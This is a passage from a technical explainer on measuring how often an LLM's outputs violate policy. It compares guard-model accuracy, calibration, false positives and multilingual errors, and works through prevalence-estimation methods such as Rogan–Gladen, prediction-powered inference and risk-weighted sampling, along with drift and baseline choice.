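In 91% of the responses, the unsafe passage was the first sentence, so the test shows little about answers that turn harmful later. A flag could also count as "on time" even if a user had already read most of the harmful sentence.

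Forecasting from a partial answer is useful for stopping the answer early but less useful for counting violations, because an answer that looks risky halfway through may end harmlessly. To count violations, an operator should use StreamGuard's score at the final token, which Kavumba and colleagues trained on the label of the complete answer.

### Accuracy when the model reads the policy

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several internal policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model matched the reference labels for every policy.

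| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the additional training | 32.5% |

The 46.3% accuracy is low partly because the metric is strict, requiring a model to label every policy correctly. If a model labels each of k policies correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability aᵏ. With ten policies, 46.3% would correspond to 92.6% accuracy on each, and GPT-5's 43.2% to 91.9%. These figures are only illustrations because OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies. It also doesn't report the number of test cases or separate missed violations from false positives. The lead over GPT-5 could therefore be small or due to chance, though the 14-point gain over the original gpt-oss model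 is more convincing.

Results on public data were mixed. The 120b model had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts to an open chatbot, it scored 79.3% and GPT-5 scored 81.0%. These tests date from October 2025, so they don't show how the model compares with later general models.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be better for more complex risks.

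### Guard models compared on responses

Many published comparisons test guard models on prompts, which is weak evidence of how well they evaluate outputs. Kavumba et al. and Lenin et al. report average F1 on the same six response benchmarks, so their results are roughly comparable. The Qwen3Guard figures are for strict mode.

| Guard model | Parameters | Text it scores | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
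| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | Finished response | 83.6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | Partial response | 83.6 |
| StreamGuard | 8 billion | Partial response | 81.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | Partial response | 81.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | Partial response | 80.4 |

Lenin and colleagues claim a lead of 2.6 points over the strongest streaming guard, but their comparison leaves out StreamGuard. Including it reduces the lead to 1.7. They also chose their decision rule using the same benchmarks they tested on. When they chose it on one half of the data and tested on the other, the score was 83.3, so reusing the benchmarks made little difference.

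A larger model isn't necessarily more accurate. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Gen also averages 83.6, and Zaratiana and colleagues report that the much smaller GLiGuard had the second-best average on four response benchmarks. Reasoning doesn't always help either. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares guard models that handle both images and text. A 2-billion-parameter model that wrote only a label averaged 77.3 on response harmfulness, compared with 76.6 for a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model. The reasoning models scored slightly higher on the smaller text benchmarks.

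Small differences between papers mean little, because the test data may not match. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, Lek and colleagues' results almost exactly match Kavumba and colleagues' on two of the benchmarks, BeaverTails and XSTest-Response. On SafeRLHF, however, Lek and colleagues report an F1 of 89.7, while Kavumba and colleagues report 70.5. This 19-point gap is much larger than the differences in the table. Its cause is unclear, since both papers cite the same earlier work for their data preparation.

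### Fixed taxonomies or policies supplied by the operator

A fixed taxonomy suits an operator whose rules resemble it. OpenAI argues for letting operators supply their own policy instead, because their rules differ. A gaming forum may want to find posts about cheating, and a review site fake reviews, but typical safety taxonomies cover neither. A written policy also lets an operator respond to a new kind of harm before there are enough examples to train a classifier.

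The argument for training a classifier is that a short written policy can't settle every borderline case, while thousands of labelled examples show where the boundary runs. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds that a broad label like "self-harm" doesn't specify a boundary, since it covers both encouraging suicide and asking for support. This is a sound objection to coarse taxonomies, but not to supplied policies, which can also include borderline examples.

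The two approaches also overlap. Llama Guard receives its taxonomy as text, and GLiGuard lets the operator choose tasks and labels, but only from those it supports. A model that accepts a policy as input may still apply the definitions it learned in training. To check, an operator can have the model label the same outputs under two policies that should produce different labels, such as the first and last policies in the overdose table. If the labels barely change, the model isn't following the policy.

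The published evidence doesn't settle which approach is more accurate on a particular operator's rules, because most benchmarks use their own definitions of harm. OpenAI's concession suggests that a model that reads the policy is the better choice while the rules are new or change often. It also suggests that once the rules are stable and people have labelled enough outputs, a trained classifier will probably be more accurate and cheaper. The operator can also use both, as OpenAI does for biology and self-harm, where small classifiers find the relevant content and Safety Reasoner reviews it.

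### What a score of 0.9 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 90 of every 100 outputs with a score of 0.9 are violations. A common measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error (ECE), groups labels by the classifier's confidence in them and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident in 900 labels, of which 85% are correct, and 60% confident in another 100, of which 60% are correct. Its ECE is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09.

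Lek and colleagues measured ECE on seven datasets of prompts and responses. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average, 0.088, compared with 0.109 for WildGuard, a guard model from 2024, and 0.138 for the largest Qwen3Guard. But a single model's ECE varied greatly between datasets. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 0.025 on XSTest-Response and 0.266 on BeaverTails. Qwen3Guard was better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard on BeaverTails, with an ECE of 0.120 compared with 0.142. A low average ECE therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's scores will be reliable on an operator's own traffic.

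Like precision, calibration depends on prevalence. LLaDA-Guard's formula gave a probability of 0.88 in the earlier example because it assumes that safe and unsafe outputs are equally common. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, the same evidence gives a probability of exp(2) × 0.01 / (exp(2) × 0.01 + 0.99), or about 0.07.

A poorly calibrated classifier can score badly at its default threshold even if it ranks outputs well. On SafeRLHF, Google's smallest ShieldGemma model had an F1 of only 26 out of 100 at a threshold of 0.5. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank violations above acceptable outputs across all thresholds, was 91. The model gave many violations scores below 0.5, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them. An operator should therefore choose the threshold using labelled outputs from its own traffic instead of accepting the default.

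### Why acceptable outputs get flagged

Lenin and colleagues distinguish three causes of false positives on responses:

- The answer is close to a real policy boundary, such as an explanation of how a type of malware works so that engineers can defend against it.
- An ordinary answer contains a word with a harmful second meaning, such as "shoot" in advice on photography.
- The answer is safe but the prompt was not, and the classifier reacts to the prompt.

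Lek and colleagues tested for the last two. They counted how many harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito", each guard model flagged. They also paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. A classifier that judges the response should give the same label both times. The F1 column shows the average of their results on three response benchmarks.

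| Guard model | Response F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | Increase in flagged safe responses when the prompt is unsafe (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 90.4 | 23.0% | 30.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 89.5 | 19.8% | 42.4 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 89.3 | 12.1% | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 86.1 | 19.7% | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2 | 5.2% | 20.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.2 | 6.8% | 13.2 |

The guard models with the highest F1 flagged more harmless prompts than the Llama Guard models did, so F1 alone is a poor basis for choosing between them. NemoGuard barely reacts to the prompt, which Lek and colleagues attribute to its separate instructions for classifying prompts and responses.

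The last column matters when an operator tracks outputs over time. Suppose more users start asking dangerous questions and the model refuses all of them. Its behaviour is as safe as before, but a classifier that reacts to prompts would flag more outputs. It is better to keep the prompt and measure how often the classifier flags refusals. Leaving out the prompt would avoid the extra flags, but the classifier couldn't then apply rules that depend on the question, such as the second overdose policy.

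### Languages other than English

A classifier that works well in English can miss harmful text or flag harmless text in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that, during development, classifiers missed many more harmful prompts after translation. Adding translations of only the harmful examples to the training data then taught the classifier to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

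The released model's training data include translations of harmful and harmless prompts in 46 languages, but this only partly solved the problem. The 0.8-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged 16.2% of safe prompts in a group of mostly European languages, 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil. The report gives two false positive rates for English, 4.3% and 22.1%, and the Indic rate is more than three times the higher one. The 4-billion-parameter version still flagged 60.7% of safe Indic prompts.

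To classify responses, Lenin and colleagues trained a separate version of HaloGuard 2.0 on about a million conversations in 17 languages. It reached an F1 of 83.1 on the multilingual benchmark PolyGuardPrompts, compared with 78.1 for the best competing model. HaloGuard probably had an advantage, because its training data and the benchmark both come from the PolyGuard project.

There is less evidence on how models that read a policy perform across languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but it used exam questions in a chat setting and states that this doesn't directly measure classification. An operator with users in several languages should therefore label a sample of answers in each language and calculate the error rates separately, because a classifier can have a good overall average and still flag most safe answers in one language.

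### Disagreements about what counts as harmful

Guard models often disagree because their developers define harm differently. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its model gives an insult aimed at the chatbot a score near zero, because the user isn't requesting anything harmful. A classifier for abusive language would flag the same message.

Qwen3Guard's measured accuracy depends on how unsafe content is defined. Its strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, while its loose mode does not. Switching the 8-billion-parameter streaming version from strict to loose raised its F1 on ToxicChat prompts from 75.3 to 80.1, but lowered its F1 on the Aegis benchmark from 85.7 to 75.5.

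*HaloGuard 1.0* also reviewed 1,420 cases in which the model's label differed from the benchmark's, and judged the benchmark wrong in 51.5% of them. The supposed errors included "harmful" labels on a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" and a request for a joke about men. The paper judged the benchmark wrong in 77% of the cases where the model had passed a prompt labelled harmful, but in only 3% of those where the model had flagged a prompt labelled safe. Correcting the labels raised the smaller model's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3.

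Some of these labels look wrong, but the corrected score is probably too favourable. The developers judged the cases by their own constitution, so a "mislabel" may just be a difference in policy. They also reviewed only the apparent errors, so they would have missed any prompt that both the model and the benchmark wrongly labelled safe. An operator who compares two guard models should therefore have people label, under the operator's own policy, the outputs on which the models disagree and some of those on which they agree.

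## From flagged outputs to a violation rate

An operator can use labels on single outputs to decide which answers to block or review. The operator also needs the prevalence, the share of all outputs that violate the policy, to check whether a model is violating it more often than last month or more often than forecast before release. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the flagged share was almost three times the prevalence, and the ratio can be much higher when violations are rarer.

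### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 outputs and 1 in 10,000 violates the policy. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of the 100 violations and about 1,000 of the 999,900 acceptable outputs. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. It flags about 10.9 in 10,000 outputs, about eleven times the true violation rate.

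Let π be the prevalence, r the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The flagged share, or apparent rate, is

a = r·π + f·(1 − π)

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They rearrange this equation to give the error as a fraction of the true prevalence:

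(a − π)/π = f/π − (1 − r + f)

In the example, f/π is 10 and the part in brackets is about 0.1, so the apparent rate is too high by 990%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would slightly increase the overstatement, because the classifier would flag ten more outputs. Halving the false positive rate would reduce the apparent rate from 10.9 to 5.9 in 10,000. For this reason, Pinterest tunes its labelling prompts mainly to limit false positives.

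The error is zero when π = f/(1 − r + f), which is about 1% for this classifier. At a higher prevalence, missed violations outnumber false positives, so the apparent rate is too low.

Flag counts also understate changes in the number of violations. If violations double from 100 to 200, flags rise by only 8%, from 1,090 to 1,180.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the operator knows r and f, the equation for the apparent rate has only one unknown. Moving f to the left gives a − f = π(r − f), so

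π = (a − f)/(r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, a is 0.0010899, so π = 0.0000899/0.899 = 0.0001, which is the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

The numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight error in f changes the result a lot. The table shows the corrected results for the same flags under different assumed error rates.

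| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Estimated violations per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 90% | 1.0 |
| 0.09% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 0.11% | 90% | −0.1 |
| 0.10% | 80% | 1.1 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate doubles the estimated violation rate or makes it negative, while an error of 10 percentage points in the sensitivity barely changes it.

Few operators can measure a false positive rate that precisely. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

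Var(π) ≈ [Var(a) + π²·Var(r) + (1 − π)²·Var(f)] / (r − f)²

Suppose people have labelled 10,000 acceptable outputs and 100 violations to measure the two error rates. The standard error of the estimated prevalence is then 3.5 in 10,000, more than three times the prevalence, and 99% of the variance comes from estimating f. Reducing f's contribution to the standard error to 0.2 in 10,000 would take about three million labelled acceptable outputs, three times as many outputs as the operator wants to measure.

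Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between LLM and human labels approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. In the example f is 92% of the measured rate, so the bias is well worth removing, but the correction is also least reliable when f is this close to the measured rate.

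Even when the behaviour is common, uncertain error rates can make the corrected figure imprecise. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the same correction to estimate how often language models agree with authoritarian statements in open-ended answers. It accounted for uncertainty in its judges' error rates by repeatedly resampling the human-labelled data. For EuroLLM 9B, the estimate was 52%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 100%.

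### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating r and f separately. People label a random sample of outputs, and the operator compares the share the classifier flags in that sample, a_L, with the share people find to be violations, v_L. The difference is the classifier's bias, which the operator subtracts from the flagged share in the unlabelled traffic:

π = a − (a_L − v_L)

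Suppose a classifier flags 4.0% of 100,000 unlabelled outputs. In a separate random sample of 1,000, it flags 44 and people find 34 violations. The bias is 4.4% − 3.4% = 1.0 percentage points, so the estimated prevalence is 4.0% − 1.0% = 3.0%.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the classifier:

π = v_L + λ(a − a_L)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 3.4% + 0.5 × (4.0% − 4.4%) = 3.2%. The operator chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. When unlabelled outputs greatly outnumber labelled ones, this λ is close to the share of violations among flagged outputs minus the share among passed ones. For the classifier with 8% precision, that is about 0.08, so each extra flag counts as about a twelfth of a violation.

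Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these estimators in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that in large samples PPI is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes-or-no labels a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard estimator can be. In their simulations, PPI++ usually gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

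They also tried the estimators on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers, and the researchers gave each estimator 10% of the human choices. The task was to recover Claude Opus 4's win rate against each of three other models.

| Estimator | Width of the 90% interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
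| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |
| PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

The raw judgments needed correction, because in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the intervals based on them never contained the true win rate. But each comparison had only 41 to 49 human labels, and a standard interval from those labels alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were so weak that they seem to have added nothing to the human labels.

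Rare violations cause a similar problem even with an accurate classifier. Chen and colleagues simulated prevalences between 10% and 90%, but their variance formulas also apply to the example of 1 in 10,000. If people label a random sample of 10,000 of the million outputs, those labels alone give a standard error of 1.0 in 10,000. PPI++ reduces it to 0.96, while PPI and Rogan–Gladen raise it to more than 3, so the operator would do better to ignore the classifier than to use either of them.

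None of these estimates is good enough to be useful. A random sample of 10,000 outputs contains one violation on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Human reviewers spend nearly all their effort on outputs that turn out to be acceptable.

### Sampling where violations are likely

The operator can instead have people read all 1,090 flagged outputs. They would find the 90 real violations, and dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimated total of 100 violations. This calculation doesn't require the false positive rate, but the operator still needs to know the sensitivity on current traffic, which depends on the ten violations missed among the 998,910 passed outputs.

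Weighted sampling handles flagged and passed outputs together. Dobi and colleagues give each item on Pinterest a weight

w = C^ν · (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views, s is a risk score from an existing classifier, and the exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the weight. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection. An LLM's output usually has one reader, so C is 1 and only the risk matters. The operator draws outputs with probabilities proportional to their weights, labels them, and divides by the weights to undo the uneven sampling. If Yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

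π = Σᵢ (Yᵢ/wᵢ) / Σᵢ (1/wᵢ)

Suppose flagged outputs are 100 times as likely to be sampled as passed ones. A sample of 10,000 then contains about 984 flagged outputs, 81 of them violations, compared with one violation in an ordinary random sample. When the violation rate is calculated, each flagged output counts a hundredth as much as a passed one, so the estimate remains correct on average. Its standard error is about 0.35 violations per 10,000 outputs. Ordinary random sampling would need about eight times as many labels to match that.

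Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from violations the classifier didn't flag. The sample will usually contain none of them, giving an estimate of about 0.9 in 10,000. If it contains one, the estimate rises to 2.0 in 10,000. Sampling by the classifier's score instead of its yes-or-no label reduces this uncertainty, because a violation that scored just below the threshold is then more likely to be selected than an ordinary recipe.

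In Pinterest's daily measurements, weighting by risk as well as views raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. The company keeps the absolute rates secret, so Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items with a 0.5% violation rate. With samples of 10,000, setting γ to 1 narrowed the interval by 46% compared with ignoring the risk score. Setting γ to 4 raised the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1, because a few low-risk items with very large correction factors dominated the estimate.

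The risk score doesn't have to be accurate. When the researchers made the simulated score much worse at identifying violations, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. With Rogan–Gladen, by contrast, an error in f directly biases the estimate.

This protection covers the selection of outputs, not their labels. Pinterest has an LLM label the sampled items, which it says costs about 95% less per label than human review. If an LLM labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable outputs as violations, that adds about nine false violations among the 9,016 passed outputs in the example's sample. Each counts as much as 100 flagged outputs, so the estimate returns to 10.9 in 10,000, the same error as at the start. But the labeller would mark only about 83 of the 10,000 sampled outputs as violations, so people could check them all.

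Before launching a metric, Pinterest checks its LLM labeller against the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, it sends a random part of the sample for human review. It draws that part with the same weights because an LLM's error rate on a convenient test set may differ from its rate on the content users see.

### When nothing is flagged

If an operator finds no violations in n independently sampled outputs, the prevalence may still be above zero. The probability of finding none is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives approximately

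π ≤ 3/n

When a sample contains no violations, the rule of three puts the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the violation rate at about 3 divided by the number of outputs. Zero violations in 10,000 outputs are therefore consistent with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 outputs without a violation.

The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation. If a classifier with sensitivity r reviews the outputs and flags none, the bound becomes 3/(r·n). At 90% sensitivity, the bound for the same sample is 3.3 in 10,000. As sensitivity approaches zero, the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

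Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report such a case in *Catching One in Five*. They tested a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, using generated conversations rather than real customers' orders. Typical faults were items that appeared in the cart without being ordered and orders that failed to go through after the customer confirmed them. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

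Rogan–Gladen can't correct this result. With a = 0, the formula gives −f/(r − f), which is zero if there are no false positives and negative otherwise. A zero flag rate could mean either that the agent had no defects or that the gate caught none of them. Only the human labels showed that the conversations had problems. By the rule of three, the 23 missed defects show only that the gate's sensitivity was probably below 13%, and it may have been zero.

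The LLM judge behind the gate had detected many of them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in the cart or the confirmation step. Its scoring form had no category for such faults, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An operator can test whether detected violations are going uncounted by sending known violations through the whole system and checking that they appear in the final count.

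Human review isn't perfect either. When two people independently read 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. Zhang and colleagues judged that most of the disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed, so the batch of 100 may contain more than 23 defects.

### When the classifier's own errors change

All these corrections assume that the error rates measured on labelled outputs also hold for the outputs the operator wants to count. If prevalence stays at 1 in 10,000 but the false positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, the number of flags rises from 1,090 to 1,290. An operator who corrects with the old error rates would conclude that violations had more than tripled, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

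New traffic can cause such a rise. The HaloGuard classifier described earlier flagged most safe prompts in Indic languages, so a growing number of Hindi-speaking users would increase its flags even if the violation rate stayed the same. A new version of the classifier can have the same effect. Dobi and colleagues compared several LLMs with a single human reviewer on one policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 4 percentage points higher than the reviewer's and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower, so switching between them would have changed the measured rate considerably.

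The operator needs to run the classifier on the same labelled texts after every update to detect changes in the classifier itself. This doesn't reveal the effect of new traffic, so people also have to label fresh outputs. Pinterest does both. When its measured rate jumps, it also relabels the same items and has experts review the ones that affected the estimate most before it accepts the rise as real.

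Replacing the deployed model can also change the classifier's error rates, even if the classifier and the users stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. The measure of judge quality was r − f (Youden's J), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. As a judge, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

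Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows the difference that each method estimated from Mistral Large's judgments.

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judgments | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
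| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong answer much worse, and the interval did not reveal the problem. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals, before relying on any correction. A small difference in J doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. On mathematics questions, the intervals for that difference included zero, but correcting with shared error rates still produced a lead where there was almost none. An operator who compares violation rates before and after a model upgrade should therefore label outputs from both versions.

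### Estimating the classifier's errors without new labels

Fresh labels take time, so a warning that doesn't depend on them would be useful. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) estimates whether each of a safety classifier's verdicts agrees with the operator's policy. It uses probes, which are small classifiers that take the safety classifier's internal activations as input. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed violations, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for acceptable content that was wrongly flagged.

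An LLM, GPT-5-Nano, labels training examples according to the operator's written policy. The probes learn from these labels to estimate the probability that a classifier's verdict is wrong. If that probability exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict. In tests with three classifiers and two datasets, the system caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content the classifiers had missed. The share of safe content wrongly flagged rose in three of the six combinations and fell in the other three.

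Averaging the probes' probabilities gives estimates of the classifier's error rates without new labels. Suppose the classifier passes 95% of outputs and flags 5%, and the average estimated chance of error is 2% for passed outputs and 10% for flagged ones. Violations then include 2% of the passed outputs and 90% of the flagged ones, so the estimated violation rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 90% = 6.4%. This works only while the probes' probabilities match the real error frequencies on current traffic. Drift can break that match, so the estimate is least reliable when traffic has drifted, which is also when the operator most needs it.

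Sandoval and Topcu therefore use the probes mainly to raise an alarm. They tested the alarm with Llama Guard 3 by adding a category of harmful content that the probes hadn't seen in training and gradually increasing its share of the traffic to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, ten for each of ten categories, typically when the new content reached 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs in which nothing had changed. A simpler monitor compares the distribution of the classifier's confidence scores with an earlier one. It also detected all 100 changes, at 13.4% of traffic, and had no false alarms, so the probes are hard to prefer if they are used only as an alarm.

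The advantage of the probes is that the operator can repair them. After an alarm, the researchers labelled some of the new traffic and retrained the probes. This brought accuracy back to within five percentage points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels per case. Training and repair therefore need labels, although monitoring doesn't.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated all the changes in traffic, using single-turn conversations in English. The operator needs access to the classifier's activations, which most commercial APIs don't provide. When the researchers introduced several harmful categories one after another, two of the later ones raised no alarm. The typical detection point of 11.5% is more than a thousand times the prevalence of 1 in 10,000, so a change in very rare violations would probably go unnoticed until people labelled a weighted sample.

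## What to compare current behaviour against

A violation rate of 0.37% may be normal for one chatbot and alarming for another. To tell which, an operator compares the rate with a reference distribution. A difference can come from the prompts as well as from the model, so what the operator can conclude from it depends on the choice of reference.

### The prompt mix and the model's responses

Let D(x) be the share of traffic made up of prompt x, and M(y | x) the probability that the deployed system answers x with y. M covers the system prompt and any tools as well as the model. With an evaluator B, the share of outputs that get the score s is

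P(s) = Σₓ D(x) · Σ_y M(y | x) · [B(x, y) = s]

The bracket is 1 if the output has that score and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator stays the same, P can change only if D or M changes.

For a flag rate, the operator can group prompts into kinds. If kind k makes up a share w_k of the traffic and the classifier flags a share q_k of the answers to it, then

flag rate = Σₖ w_k · q_k

The table gives an invented example with two kinds of prompt.

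| | Ordinary prompts | Sensitive prompts | Total flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90% of traffic, 0.1% flagged | 10% of traffic, 1% flagged | 0.19% |
| February | 70% of traffic, 0.1% flagged | 30% of traffic, 1% flagged | 0.37% |
| March | 70% of traffic, 0.1% flagged | 30% of traffic, 0.5% flagged | 0.22% |

The total almost doubles from January to February, although the model answers each kind of prompt exactly as before. By March the model is safer on sensitive prompts and no worse on ordinary ones, but the total is still higher than in January. An operator who tracked only the total would conclude that the model had got worse.

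The rise of 0.03 percentage points from January to March combines a change in the mix and a change in the model, and the amount attributed to each depends on which change is counted first. At January's flag rates, the new mix adds 0.18 points, and the improved model then takes away 0.15. At January's mix, the improved model takes away 0.05 points, and the new mix then adds 0.08. An operator who reports the model's contribution should therefore state which mix the calculation used.

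### Five possible references

| Reference | What stays the same | What a difference reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | The prompts | A change in the model or the system around it | Behaviour on prompts outside the set |
| Last month's traffic | Nothing | A change in what users receive | The cause, and slow change |
| Outputs of a certified version | The approved version's record | All change since approval | The cause, unless both versions get the same prompts |
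| Traffic reweighted to a constant mix | The share of each kind of prompt | A change in the model | New kinds of prompt, and changes within a kind |
| Old prompts replayed through a new model | Real conversations up to the last prompt | A change in the model, before release | New uses, and how users will react |

A certified version is one that passed the operator's own review. Its stored outputs are a stable reference, but they respond to older prompts. If the operator also keeps the old version running, it can send a sample of today's prompts to both versions. The prompt distribution D is then the same for both, so any difference in outputs beyond noise comes from the model M.

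Reweighting needs no second model. The operator multiplies the current flag rate for each kind of prompt by that kind's share in the reference period, then adds the results. In the example, this gives 0.19% for February, which correctly shows no change in the model, and 0.14% for March, which shows the improvement. The method's accuracy depends on how prompts are grouped. If users' medical questions shift from colds to overdoses, the share of medical prompts may stay constant while their flag rate rises. A kind of prompt that did not exist in the reference period has an old share of zero, so reweighting ignores it. If a common kind has become rare, its current flag rate is estimated from only a few outputs but still gets its old, large weight.

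The reweighted figure also does not reflect what users experience. Users received nearly twice as many flagged outputs in February as in January, and the operator has to deal with these whether or not the model caused the rise. It therefore makes sense to track the raw rate and use the other references to explain its changes.

### The prime-number test of 2023

A well-known dispute shows how much the choice of fixed prompts matters. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought the result to a wide audience.

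Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the test couldn't distinguish a model that checks for divisors from one that always answers "prime". They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence its capability had declined.

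Chen and colleagues then revised the test, adding 500 random composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. The last row of the table follows from the other two, assuming accuracy on the primes stayed the same in the revised test.

| Test | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| The 500 composites alone | 70.4% | 99.8% |

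The same two models can therefore show a collapse, a moderate decline or a large improvement, depending on the share of primes. About 11% of the whole numbers in that range are prime, so on random numbers the March version would have scored about 73% and the June version about 89%. The June version would have scored higher because it answered "composite" nearly every time.

The March version did better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because most random composites have an obvious divisor such as 2 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with any factor below 30.

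Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism explains the size of the original drop, but GPT-4's behaviour did change. The prompt asked it to think step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March and four in June, because it had stopped writing out its reasoning. The instruction raised accuracy on the mixed test from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but only from 51.0% to 51.1% in June. Accuracy also fell from 83.6% to 35.2% on a task that asked for a count instead of a yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changes like these can break products built on a model, even if a different prompt would restore the old ability.

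The study's coding test counted an answer as a failure if the code didn't run directly, and the newer GPT-4 tended to add text around its code. That is a serious regression for a company whose software executes the output, but a trivial one for a person who copies the code by hand. An operator's fixed prompt set should therefore measure what its own users need. It should also include prompts with different correct answers, in several wordings, and the operator should report the results for each group separately. In a talk later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor listed sensitivity to prompt wording as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models.

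Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions only because OpenAI offered both at once. At the time, OpenAI kept such snapshots available for only a few months, so a company that depends on a provider's model should store the outputs of the version it approved.

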